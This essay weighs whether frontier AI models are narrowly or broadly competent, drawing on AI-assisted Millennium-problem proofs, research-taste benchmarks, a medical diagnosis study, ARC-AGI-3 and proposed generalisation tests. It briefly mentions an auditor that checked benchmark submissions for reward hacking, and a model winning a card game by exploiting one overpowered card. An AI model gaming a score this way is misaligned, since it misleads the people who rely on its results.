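Alpöge produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs by the next day. The proof also covers a more general hypothesis about a family of similar functions.

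Only three months earlier, a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, the attempt raised the share of zeros known to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the real parts of all zeros are below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through that proof.

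Hardly anyone expected the full proof so soon. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. A panel of forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

### A new problem or a new kind of task?

No model could have memorised these proofs, because nobody had found them before. Open problems are therefore held-out tests that outsiders can trust without seeing the training data, whereas benchmark answers may have leaked into it.

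But a new problem isn't necessarily a new kind of task. Someone who solves a crossword every day gets a new puzzle each time, but writing one would be a new kind of task. A model that has practised on thousands of theorems has learned to produce proofs that a checker accepts. The Riemann hypothesis was a new problem for such a model, but the task and the rule for a correct answer were the same.

Whether these results refute Kruer depends on what he means by a "small neighborhood" of the training tasks. If a task is close only when the model has seen a very similar one with its solution, the Riemann hypothesis was far from the training tasks, and he is wrong about mathematics. He can keep his claim if practice at the same kind of work is enough to make a task close, but then the neighbourhood is not small, because it includes every theorem that anyone can state in Lean.

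The small models in the letter-puzzle experiments could not combine two practised steps in a new order. The Riemann proof combines familiar material on a huge scale. After a first look, Tao thinks it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and other fields. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathematicians don't yet know whether it also contains a new kind of mathematics. Even if it doesn't, they had the same material and had not found this combination.

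People also supplied part of what the models needed. For Navier-Stokes, the strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked on it for several years. They combined infinitely many smooth flows in a cascade that blows up. But the forces behind these flows added up to a force that wasn't smooth, which the prize rules don't allow. The AI agents found a way to keep it smooth, a hard step that completed the existing plan.

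Alpöge guided Claude for months, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Such guidance isn't always necessary. Torres reports that most of the hundreds of other results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

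The Navier-Stokes proof may also have been closer to the training data than it looks. Buckmaster and Alpöge had drafted closely related work using OpenAI's own tools. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked OpenAI whether its model had learned from those sessions. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but the company did not answer his question about training. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore the better example of a success far from any known solution.

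### An exact statement and an automatic check

Kruer, writing before the Riemann proof, calls problems like Navier-Stokes the "absolute best case scenario" for AI agents. Mathematicians have examined the exact statement of Navier-Stokes for decades, and it is straightforward to translate into Lean because a well-tested library already defines the objects it mentions. Lean's developers also designed it to reject bogus proofs. Most knowledge work has none of these advantages.

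An automatic check helps a model in two ways, and only one of them concerns training. During training, it gives a reliable reward, so the model can practise on as many theorems as the developer can supply. During use, it catches mistakes, so the model can correct them. Suppose a model wrote each line of a proof correctly 99.99% of the time. Its chance of writing 17 million lines without a mistake would be

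0.9999^17,000,000 ≈ 10⁻⁷³⁸

which is practically zero. With a checker, it would instead have about 1,700 faulty lines to find and repair. Part of the success in mathematics may therefore come from having a checker at hand, and a firm that built one for some other kind of work might benefit from it even without retraining the model.

In mathematics, AI-written proofs have also been poor in qualities that the checker doesn't test, such as readability. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof he received from Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read", and he called one of the papers they released in September "AI slop". Alpöge published no readable version of the Riemann proof, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. This fits Kruer's account well, since models were excellent at the work a program could check and poor at readability, which it couldn't. But haste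 also played a role. Buckmaster and Alpöge brought their September papers forward after news of their progress reached OpenAI, and by November they and Matei Coiculescu had a readable proof for fluids without friction, again with heavy help from AI.

Even a very exact problem statement can fail to capture what people want solved. The official Navier-Stokes problem has allowed solvers to add an outside force since 2000, and OpenAI's proof used that option. The model didn't invent this approach, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already chosen it. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the proof settled the prize problem but left the most important one unsolved. If a specification that experts examined for 26 years had such a gap, a company's instructions for its monthly accounts will probably have more.

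Kruer also suspects that the headline results depend more on the number of agents searching than on how well each one reasons. A search by 10,000 agents fits this idea. He also points to small open models that reproduced security flaws first found by Anthropic's more capable Mythos model. But finding a flaw again may be much easier than finding it the first time, when nobody knows it exists. A better test would give the Navier-Stokes problem to 10,000 agents running on a weaker model.

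Large searches make success look more typical than it is. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying it tried its model on all the open Millennium problems. At the time of that announcement, it had solved one. The proofs show that frontier models can succeed on problems far from solved examples, but not how often they do.

### Work that a lab can reproduce

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, explains the same successes differently. In robotics, the sim-to-real gap is the difference between a simulation and the world where the robot has to work. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), he argues that this gap also determines which office jobs AI can learn.

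His example of a small gap is walking. The robotics company Figure trained a robot in simulation, where it got years of practice in a few hours, and the real robot could then walk without any adjustments. Hammering a nail is harder to simulate because the hammer moves in the hand, while the floor stays still when a robot walks. If the simulation gets any of the forces wrong, the robot learns a technique that works only in the simulation.

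A model can practise real mathematics and programming in training, as it can walking, because a proof or a program follows the same rules there as in use. Lee makes the same point about the board game Go, at which DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself. In his view, developers know how to reach superhuman performance on any task they can reproduce in training. But almost every office profession involves dealing with other people, whom nobody can simulate accurately.

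Kruer and Lee agree about mathematics, but Kruer stresses exact scores and Lee stresses faithful simulation, and some tasks allow only one of these. An estate agent's work can be scored exactly by the sale price, but a lab can't reproduce the buyers. If a model could learn to sell houses well from such scores alone, the lack of a faithful simulation would matter less than Lee thinks. Software can be simulated faithfully, since a program runs in training just as it will in use, but no simple rule can check whether a colleague will find it easy to change in five years.

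Unlike a general appeal to coverage, Lee's account avoids circular reasoning about what counts as close to training. An outsider can often judge whether a lab could reproduce a job before seeing the results and without knowing what the lab trained on. Lee also predicts that AI won't begin to cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028, although many people expect it to. He will have been wrong if it transforms law, architecture, sales or university teaching by then, but his explanation may be wrong even if it doesn't, since firms can be slow to adopt a capable system.

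His claim that people are almost impossible to simulate is true only to a degree, since developers already train models in simulated customer support departments. The simulated customers are cruder than real ones, but a simulation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Skills that a model learns in one kind of work can also help in another, as when training on office tasks helped with software tasks. A lab may therefore not need to reproduce every part of a lawyer's job to train a model that does useful legal work.

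Kruer's account could also be refuted, though he gives no date. He expects only three kinds of firm to accept fully autonomous AI: those that can easily tolerate failure, those with a few narrow tasks and clear limits, and those that can afford exact specification. If hospitals or law firms came to rely on unsupervised models for varied and loosely specified work, he would be wrong. The Riemann proof doesn't favour either him or his opponents, because he had already called mathematics the best case, and people who believe in broad competence would also have expected progress there.

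### Choosing experiments

Research in other fields is a better test, because much of it depends on judgement. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research. They wrote eight tasks from scratch, in areas such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, and kept them secret. No solutions exist online, and a solution to a similar problem can't simply be reused.

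The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of computing time on one H100, an AI processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and at least two attempted each task. The best human attempt on each task became the standard for comparison.

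For a given score, the measure is

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

The multiplier compares how long the best expert attempt and the model take to reach the same score, which is the lower of their two final scores. For example, if the best expert attempt reaches its final score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 17.4 hours, the multiplier is 2.3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, the highest of 20 models.

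The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but by an uncertain amount. The comparison disadvantaged the models in one way, because each model's result averages six runs on a task, while the human standard is the best attempt. Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did.

This result is hard to explain if models work only on tasks close to those they have seen. The problems were new, and a model can't learn to choose the next experiment by memorising solutions. Models didn't often succeed by cheating, either. An automatic auditor found no reward hacking in the official submissions of the current frontier models, although the auditor ran on Opus 5.5 itself, and people checked only the submissions it flagged.

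But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and they accept that this may overstate progress. Every submission gets a numerical score, so the tasks have the clear levels of performance that Kruer requires. They also run entirely on computers that a lab owns, which makes AI research one of the easiest jobs to reproduce in training. The result therefore adds to the list of things that models do well, but only with tasks of the kind both sceptics expect them to handle. It also doesn't cover choosing which problem to study.

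### Judging ideas before anyone has tried them

Models do much worse when there is no quick score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

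With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. Someone who guessed on every pair would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. The newer models may therefore be no worse than the earlier one, whose 60% could be partly luck. The 17-point gap between the best model and the human estimate is more reliable.

*TASTE* and *TasteVal* test different things, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. In *TasteVal*, a model gets the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so it can recover from a bad idea. In *TASTE*, it makes one choice and gets no feedback. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, *TASTE* also scores models against expert preferences, not against how the research turned out. A model's choice could differ from the experts' and still be right, although scores near chance suggest that the models judged quality with little consistency.

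*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing models' ideas with research people did later. Six models read scientific literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas. The study compared these with what the same communities published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods, but rarely proposed the concrete approaches and plans that people went on to pursue.

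Matching a later paper is a strict test, because a good idea that nobody tried would count as a miss. To check for this, experts reviewed proposals and real papers without knowing which was which. The gap between the two was smallest in presentation and largest in expected success. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked.

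A plan for a study that nobody has run has no exact specification of success, and the only faithful way to test it is to run the study. The poor results on proposals therefore fit both Kruer and Lee. A simpler explanation, that predicting which research will succeed is very hard, could account for only part of these results, because people were estimated to do clearly better on *TASTE*.

### Diagnosing patients on paper

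Medicine might seem unlike mathematics and code. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

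The physicians could consult reference materials on the journal cases. A system that had only memorised famous cases should have done much worse on typical ones, but MAI-DxO's score fell by just three points.

Diagnosis is very different from proving theorems, so an account that limits AI to mathematics and programming is too narrow. But each simulated case has a known answer, and the patient exists only as information that the system can request. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or refuse a test. Lee would therefore expect the system's lead to shrink in a clinic, whereas a system with broad competence should keep most of it. The study shows how well a system can do once someone has turned a medical problem into a well-defined task.

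### What coverage leaves unexplained

These results fit the view that models do best where developers can give them a lot of practice and score them reliably. Models are better at proving theorems and choosing experiments than at judging proposals, and even their proofs are more often correct than well written.

Part of this pattern, though, arises because some successes are easier to demonstrate than others. Mathematicians can check a proof, so a model that proves a famous theorem makes headlines. If a model gave a family unusually good advice about caring for an elderly parent, nobody could demonstrate that as clearly. Well-defined tasks would therefore dominate any list of AI's greatest achievements even if models were equally good at everything else. The tests of research proposals are valuable because they look for ability where success is harder to see, but they cover only one kind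 of judgement.

Coverage is also better at explaining where models succeed than how far they get. The labs' heavy use of mathematics in training was publicly known, but the forecasters still gave a 10% chance of another Millennium problem being solved. Practice on solved problems doesn't automatically enable a model to solve open ones. The models that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis must have learned something that carries over to very different problems, such as how to connect distant ideas or notice that an approach is failing.

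Kruer's claim that models fail after small changes *within* a kind of task they have practised therefore fits these results worst. His claim that ability stops at the edge of such tasks fits better, but testing it takes more than a list of successes. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding, and the Riemann proof does not rule that out.

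## What evidence would tell narrow competence from broad competence?

Nobody outside the labs knows the full range of tasks a frontier model practised in training, so it is hard to test whether its ability extends beyond them. Developers train these models on vast collections of text and tasks and keep most of the contents secret. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests testing models on something unusual, but concedes that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what it was trained on.

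Because training details are secret, a sceptic can attribute any success to similar training tasks, and an optimist can blame any failure on training that was not yet broad enough. Outsiders can't check either explanation, but they can still learn from a result if both sides say beforehand how likely they think it is.

### How much one result should count

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, shows how much a result should change the odds between two views:

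new odds = old odds × (probability of the result under one view ÷ probability under the other)

The figures in this example are invented:

| Result | Probability if competence is narrow | Probability if competence is broad | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model fails a very hard test | 90% | 60% | 1.5 times towards narrow |
| A model passes a different, easier test | 5% | 50% | 10 times towards broad |

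Someone who began with even odds would put narrow competence at 60% after the failure alone, and broad competence at 91% after the success alone. It would take six independent failures like this one to outweigh one such success (1.5⁶ is about 11). If a model fails six tests because it can't read one kind of picture, those failures together count for little more than one.

A failure can be stronger evidence than a success. If a narrow model would fail an easy task half the time and a broad one only 5% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the model is narrow by 10. The counting errors of o3 are closer to this case than to the one in the table.

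Secrecy weakens the evidence from successes in particular. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the developer trained the model on tasks just like the second test, in which case even a narrow model would pass half the time. The probability of success under the narrow view is then

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5% ≈ 16%

and the success moves the odds by a factor of about three instead of ten. A good test therefore needs tasks that training is very unlikely to have covered.

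### Tasks generated at random

A computer can generate tasks that probably nobody has written down before. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) does this with deterministic finite automata, which are imaginary machines that read a string one letter at a time. Each letter determines the machine's next state. The machine accepts the string if it finishes in one of certain chosen states, and rejects it otherwise.

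For example, a machine might have three states in a circle, moving to the next state at each *b* and staying put at each *a*. If it accepts only in its starting state, it accepts exactly the strings in which the number of *b*s is a multiple of three. With three states and three letters, there are 3⁹ × 2³ = 157,464 ways to define such a machine, although many of these machines accept the same strings.

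The models had to infer the rule from examples, then either judge a new string or complete one so that the machine would accept it. A broadly competent model should find such a simple rule whatever its training contained, while a narrowly competent one should struggle. The study compared the language models with n-gram models, which only count the short runs of letters in the examples. N-gram models can't keep track of a machine's state, so they can't solve every automaton, however long the runs they count. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Reveal Limits of LLMs*, another version of the same study, reports that they still did better than the language models on both tasks with three-state machines.

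This result favours the narrow view, but the n-gram models had an advantage. In some random automata, a particular letter always leads to the same state, so every string ending in *a*, for example, belongs to the language, and counting endings works very well. Random strings also have no meaning, and a system could be very good at law and accountancy without being good at random strings. Many people might do badly too, so a human baseline would help.

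The study dates from January 2025, and repeating it with current models would be more informative. The new test should report results with and without code, because a program can simply try all 157,464 machines against the examples.

### Problems written after training ended

A problem published after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. A model that relies on memorised answers should score lower on these problems than on older ones of equal difficulty, while a model with a general method should do equally well on both.

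*Beyond Memorization* (2026) similarly compares models' performance on published and newly written problems. Models had to construct an automaton that accepts a given set of strings. All of them answered every factual question about automata correctly. They solved 84–90% of 90 publicly available problems, but only 20.67–59.12% of 180 new ones. Hints mainly fixed shallow errors and did not repair automata that were inconsistent as a whole.

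The models had clearly learned the definitions, so missing definitions can't explain the drop. Some of it might be because the generated problems were harder, since published exercises often have tidy solutions and generated problems may not.

Comparing two models whose training ended at different times would help to show whether a model does worse on recent problems because they are new to it or because they are harder. In a hypothetical case, model A's training ended in January and model B's in July, and both solve 70% of the contest problems from the previous autumn. On problems published in April, B solves 68% and A solves 55%. The likelier explanation for this gap is that B saw the April problems, or discussions of them, in training. Greater difficulty alone can't explain it, because B scored about as well on the April problems as on the autumn ones.

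A model whose performance did not drop could still be narrowly competent, because April's contest problems, like the open problems in mathematics, are new examples of a familiar kind of task.

### Games without instructions

Games whose rules the player has to discover are closer to a new kind of task. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a set of them, ARC-AGI-3, as part of a series of tests created by the AI researcher François Chollet. In the earlier tests, the player saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to infer the rule that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. People take about 30 seconds on an average task from the first test and 300 seconds on one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

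Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the new test in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the number people take when playing for the first time. A model gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline.

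If competence is narrow, models should do badly on unfamiliar games until developers train them on similar ones. If it is broad, they should learn a new game about as quickly as a person does. ARC Prize points out that some of its games are hidden, so models can't memorise them.

The early results matched the narrow prediction. The ARC Prize team analysed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that both models stayed below 1%. Scores then rose quickly. The later figures in this table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

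| Model | Reported | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

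The failures at launch were weak evidence because the designers had looked for games that models would fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Models will do badly at first on a test chosen this way, whether their competence is narrow or broad. Epoch AI suspects a similar bias in benchmarks generally, since the ones that the best models do badly on attract the most attention.

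The later successes are also ambiguous. In nine months, a developer could have built thousands of similar games and trained a model on them. The hidden games would still have been new to the model, but it would already have practised working out the rules of grid games. Kruer would expect this sequence of failure, training and success.

Gains that needed no retraining are harder for his view to explain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games under the standard set-up. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model did far better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations; The Decoder gives the new score as 38.3%. It solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first. The model already had an ability that did not show under the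 standard set-up. Chollet accepts such settings as fair if they are available to every user and were not developed for this test.

Zeng and colleagues got even better results from existing models. Their harness, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 98.98%. Both scores are somewhat inflated, because the team reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better score. The harness also gave the models a method for investigating an unfamiliar game, so the scores show that the models could carry out the method, but not that they would have chosen it themselves.

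GPT-6 Astra did something similar without Schema. ARC Prize observed it turning games into logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

*DiG-bench* (2026) suggests that the original ARC-AGI-3 scores partly measured how well models interpret images. It rebuilt the logic of five of the games using short strings of text, and on these versions people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The copies were not exact, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout.

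Three earlier models hardly improved with practice at the card game *Earthborne Rangers*. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten rounds. Improvement during a test is better evidence of broad competence than a high starting score, which could come from training on similar games.

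A high score may not show broad competence. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a list of that researcher's work, records that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect result in more than half of its attempts at a game by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Finding the card was good play, but it let the model win without mastering the rest of the game.

### Distance from known training data

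Some developers publish their training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. Researchers could search this data for the closest match to each test question and plot the model's accuracy against the distance between the question and its match. Accuracy should fall steeply with distance if the model's competence is narrow, and stay nearly level if it is broad and the questions are equally hard.

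The results would depend on how distance is measured. An "unpuzzle" shares most of its words with a famous puzzle but needs different reasoning, while two problems with no words in common may need the same reasoning. A measure that only compares words would get both cases wrong. Open models are also usually weaker than frontier models and learn from less data, so a steep curve for an open model might not apply to a frontier model.

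de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, measured distance from the examples in a prompt instead, which an experimenter can set exactly. The study used nine tasks, such as deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of zeros. The examples came from one distribution, P, and the test questions from another, Q. The distance between them was

δ = max |P(x) − Q(x)|

which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any input x. It ranged from 0 to 0.85. Accuracy fell as the distance grew, especially when the prompt asked for a chain of thought or when the model had revised its own instructions.

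The decline fits the narrow view, but other things changed along with distance. In the maze tasks, for example, a shift could mean a larger maze, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. The four models were also from the GPT-4 generation, and de Wynter excluded reasoning models. Most importantly, a question far from the examples in a prompt may still be close to something in the training data.

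The models did not always score similarly on closely related tasks. Their best average accuracy was about 83% when they checked whether a vending machine's final balance was correct, but 16% when they had to calculate the balance themselves. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no checks right, which explains some of the gap, but a researcher who knew only that a model had practised one task could not safely predict its score on the other.

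### Recovery and internal procedures

As the letter puzzles suggested, the number of examples a model needs to recover from a failure helps show what it was missing. A model with narrow competence should need nearly as many examples of a new task as an untrained network of the same size, while a model with broad competence should need far fewer.

The number of examples a model needs is hard to interpret without comparing it with the number an untrained network needs. In de Wynter's experiments, average accuracy peaked with 50 to 100 examples in the prompt, many more than earlier work had suggested. That seems like a lot by human standards, though an untrained network could learn almost nothing from 100 examples of some tasks. The number also depends on whether the examples are in the prompt or in fine-tuning data, so both models should receive them in the same way.

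Looking inside a model could show directly whether it uses a general procedure. To test this for addition, a researcher would look for internal activity that represents the running total, change it to represent a total ten higher, and check whether the answer also rises by ten. They would then repeat the test with shopping receipts, exam marks and distances. If the same activity controls the answer each time, the model has a procedure that works across subjects, but if each subject has its own activity, the model may have learned several narrow methods.

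A network can contain information that it does not use, so a researcher has to change the network's internal activity to test whether it uses the information. Correct answers are not enough to show broad competence either, because the solar-system models of Vafa and colleagues predicted orbits without learning Newton's law. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand in ARC-AGI-3 is not internal evidence, because the model wrote it as part of its output. For closed models, only the developers and people they give access to can change the internal activity.

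### Do scores on different tests rise together?

If models' skills depend on one broad ability, a model that beats another at mathematics should usually beat it at programming too. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

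A principal component analysis by Epoch AI points to the same conclusion. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible. The best sum explained about half of the variation and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight of similar size. Epoch AI's overall index relies on this common pattern. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale.

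But broad training could produce the same pattern without broad ability. If a lab bought better data every year for mathematics, law and spreadsheets, all three scores would rise together even if training on one did nothing for the other two. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. Benchmark scores look roughly the same there as in the "deep" world, where a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated.

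The wide range of ages among the models also raises the correlations. One benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025, and a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything. Suppose that two benchmarks each had a correlation of 0.85 with release date (an invented figure) and were otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other would be about

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

which is almost exactly the median that Epoch AI found. The component that explains half of the variation may also look stronger than it is. Many models had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled these gaps using the five most similar models, which tends to make benchmarks agree.

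Epoch AI also found a weaker second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at multi-step work with computers but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

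A similar split appears in later data. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores on Epoch AI's index, on which GPT-5 is set at 150:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. These differences between subjects are small compared with the overall progress since GPT-5, but they show that a single score does not fully describe a model.

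Comparing models released within a few months of each other would remove most of the effect of age, but it would not show whether their developers had trained them on every subject. A lab could address this by testing one model before and after a known stage of training, on fields that the stage left out, as Mehta and colleagues did with software. Scores in the omitted fields should rise with the others in the deep world and barely move in the contingent world.

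### Measuring jaggedness

A model can score perfectly on a broad test and still have weaknesses. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news article, reports both the model's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and users' complaints about its failures. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing a model by a profile of its strengths and weaknesses.

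For each task i, they compare the model's score xᵢ with the average human score μᵢ, using the standard deviation σᵢ, a measure of how much people's scores vary:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

They limit zᵢ to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these values across N tasks:

J = √( (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

where z̄ is their average. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a J of 0. People's own skills are uneven too, so a model counts as jagged only where its pattern differs from theirs.

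Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | Mathematics, z | Visual reasoning, z | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved more at the weaker one. With only two tasks, J is half the difference between the two scores, so this comparison illustrates the method but doesn't measure the models' general jaggedness.

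The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from contest participants, who are much better at the subject than most adults. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would become 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The maximum score on each test also affects J. A model with perfect marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and therefore a J of 0.47, although neither test had shown a weakness. Conversely, because z is limited to 3, a model far better than people at everything would have a z of 3 on every test and a J of 0, even if some of its abilities were much stronger than others.

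A smooth profile therefore does not prove broad competence, because it could also come from training on every task in the profile. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers calculate profiles at several stages of training to see how particular data and methods affect them. This would help settle the dispute, because developers know what each stage contained. If mathematics training raised only the mathematics score, the new peak would be evidence of narrow competence, while gains in fields that the stage had left out would be evidence of transfer.

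### What each side predicts

These predictions assume that the familiar and unfamiliar tasks are equally difficult:

| Test | If competence is narrow | If competence is broad |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks generated at random | Models do badly even when the rule is simple | Models find simple rules without special training |
| A new kind of interactive game | Scores stay low until developers train on similar games | Models learn about as quickly as people from the start |
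| Problems written after training ended | Scores drop after that date | Scores stay about the same |
| Distance from published training data | Accuracy falls steeply with distance | Accuracy stays nearly level |
| Examples needed after a failure | Nearly as many as an untrained network needs | Far fewer than an untrained network needs |
| Activity inside the model | Different subjects use separate procedures | Different subjects share a procedure |
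| Fields left out of a training stage | Scores barely change | Scores rise with those in the trained fields |
| Rankings of models of similar age | Rankings differ from subject to subject | The same models tend to lead in every subject |
| Jaggedness profile during training | Only the trained skills improve | Other skills improve too |
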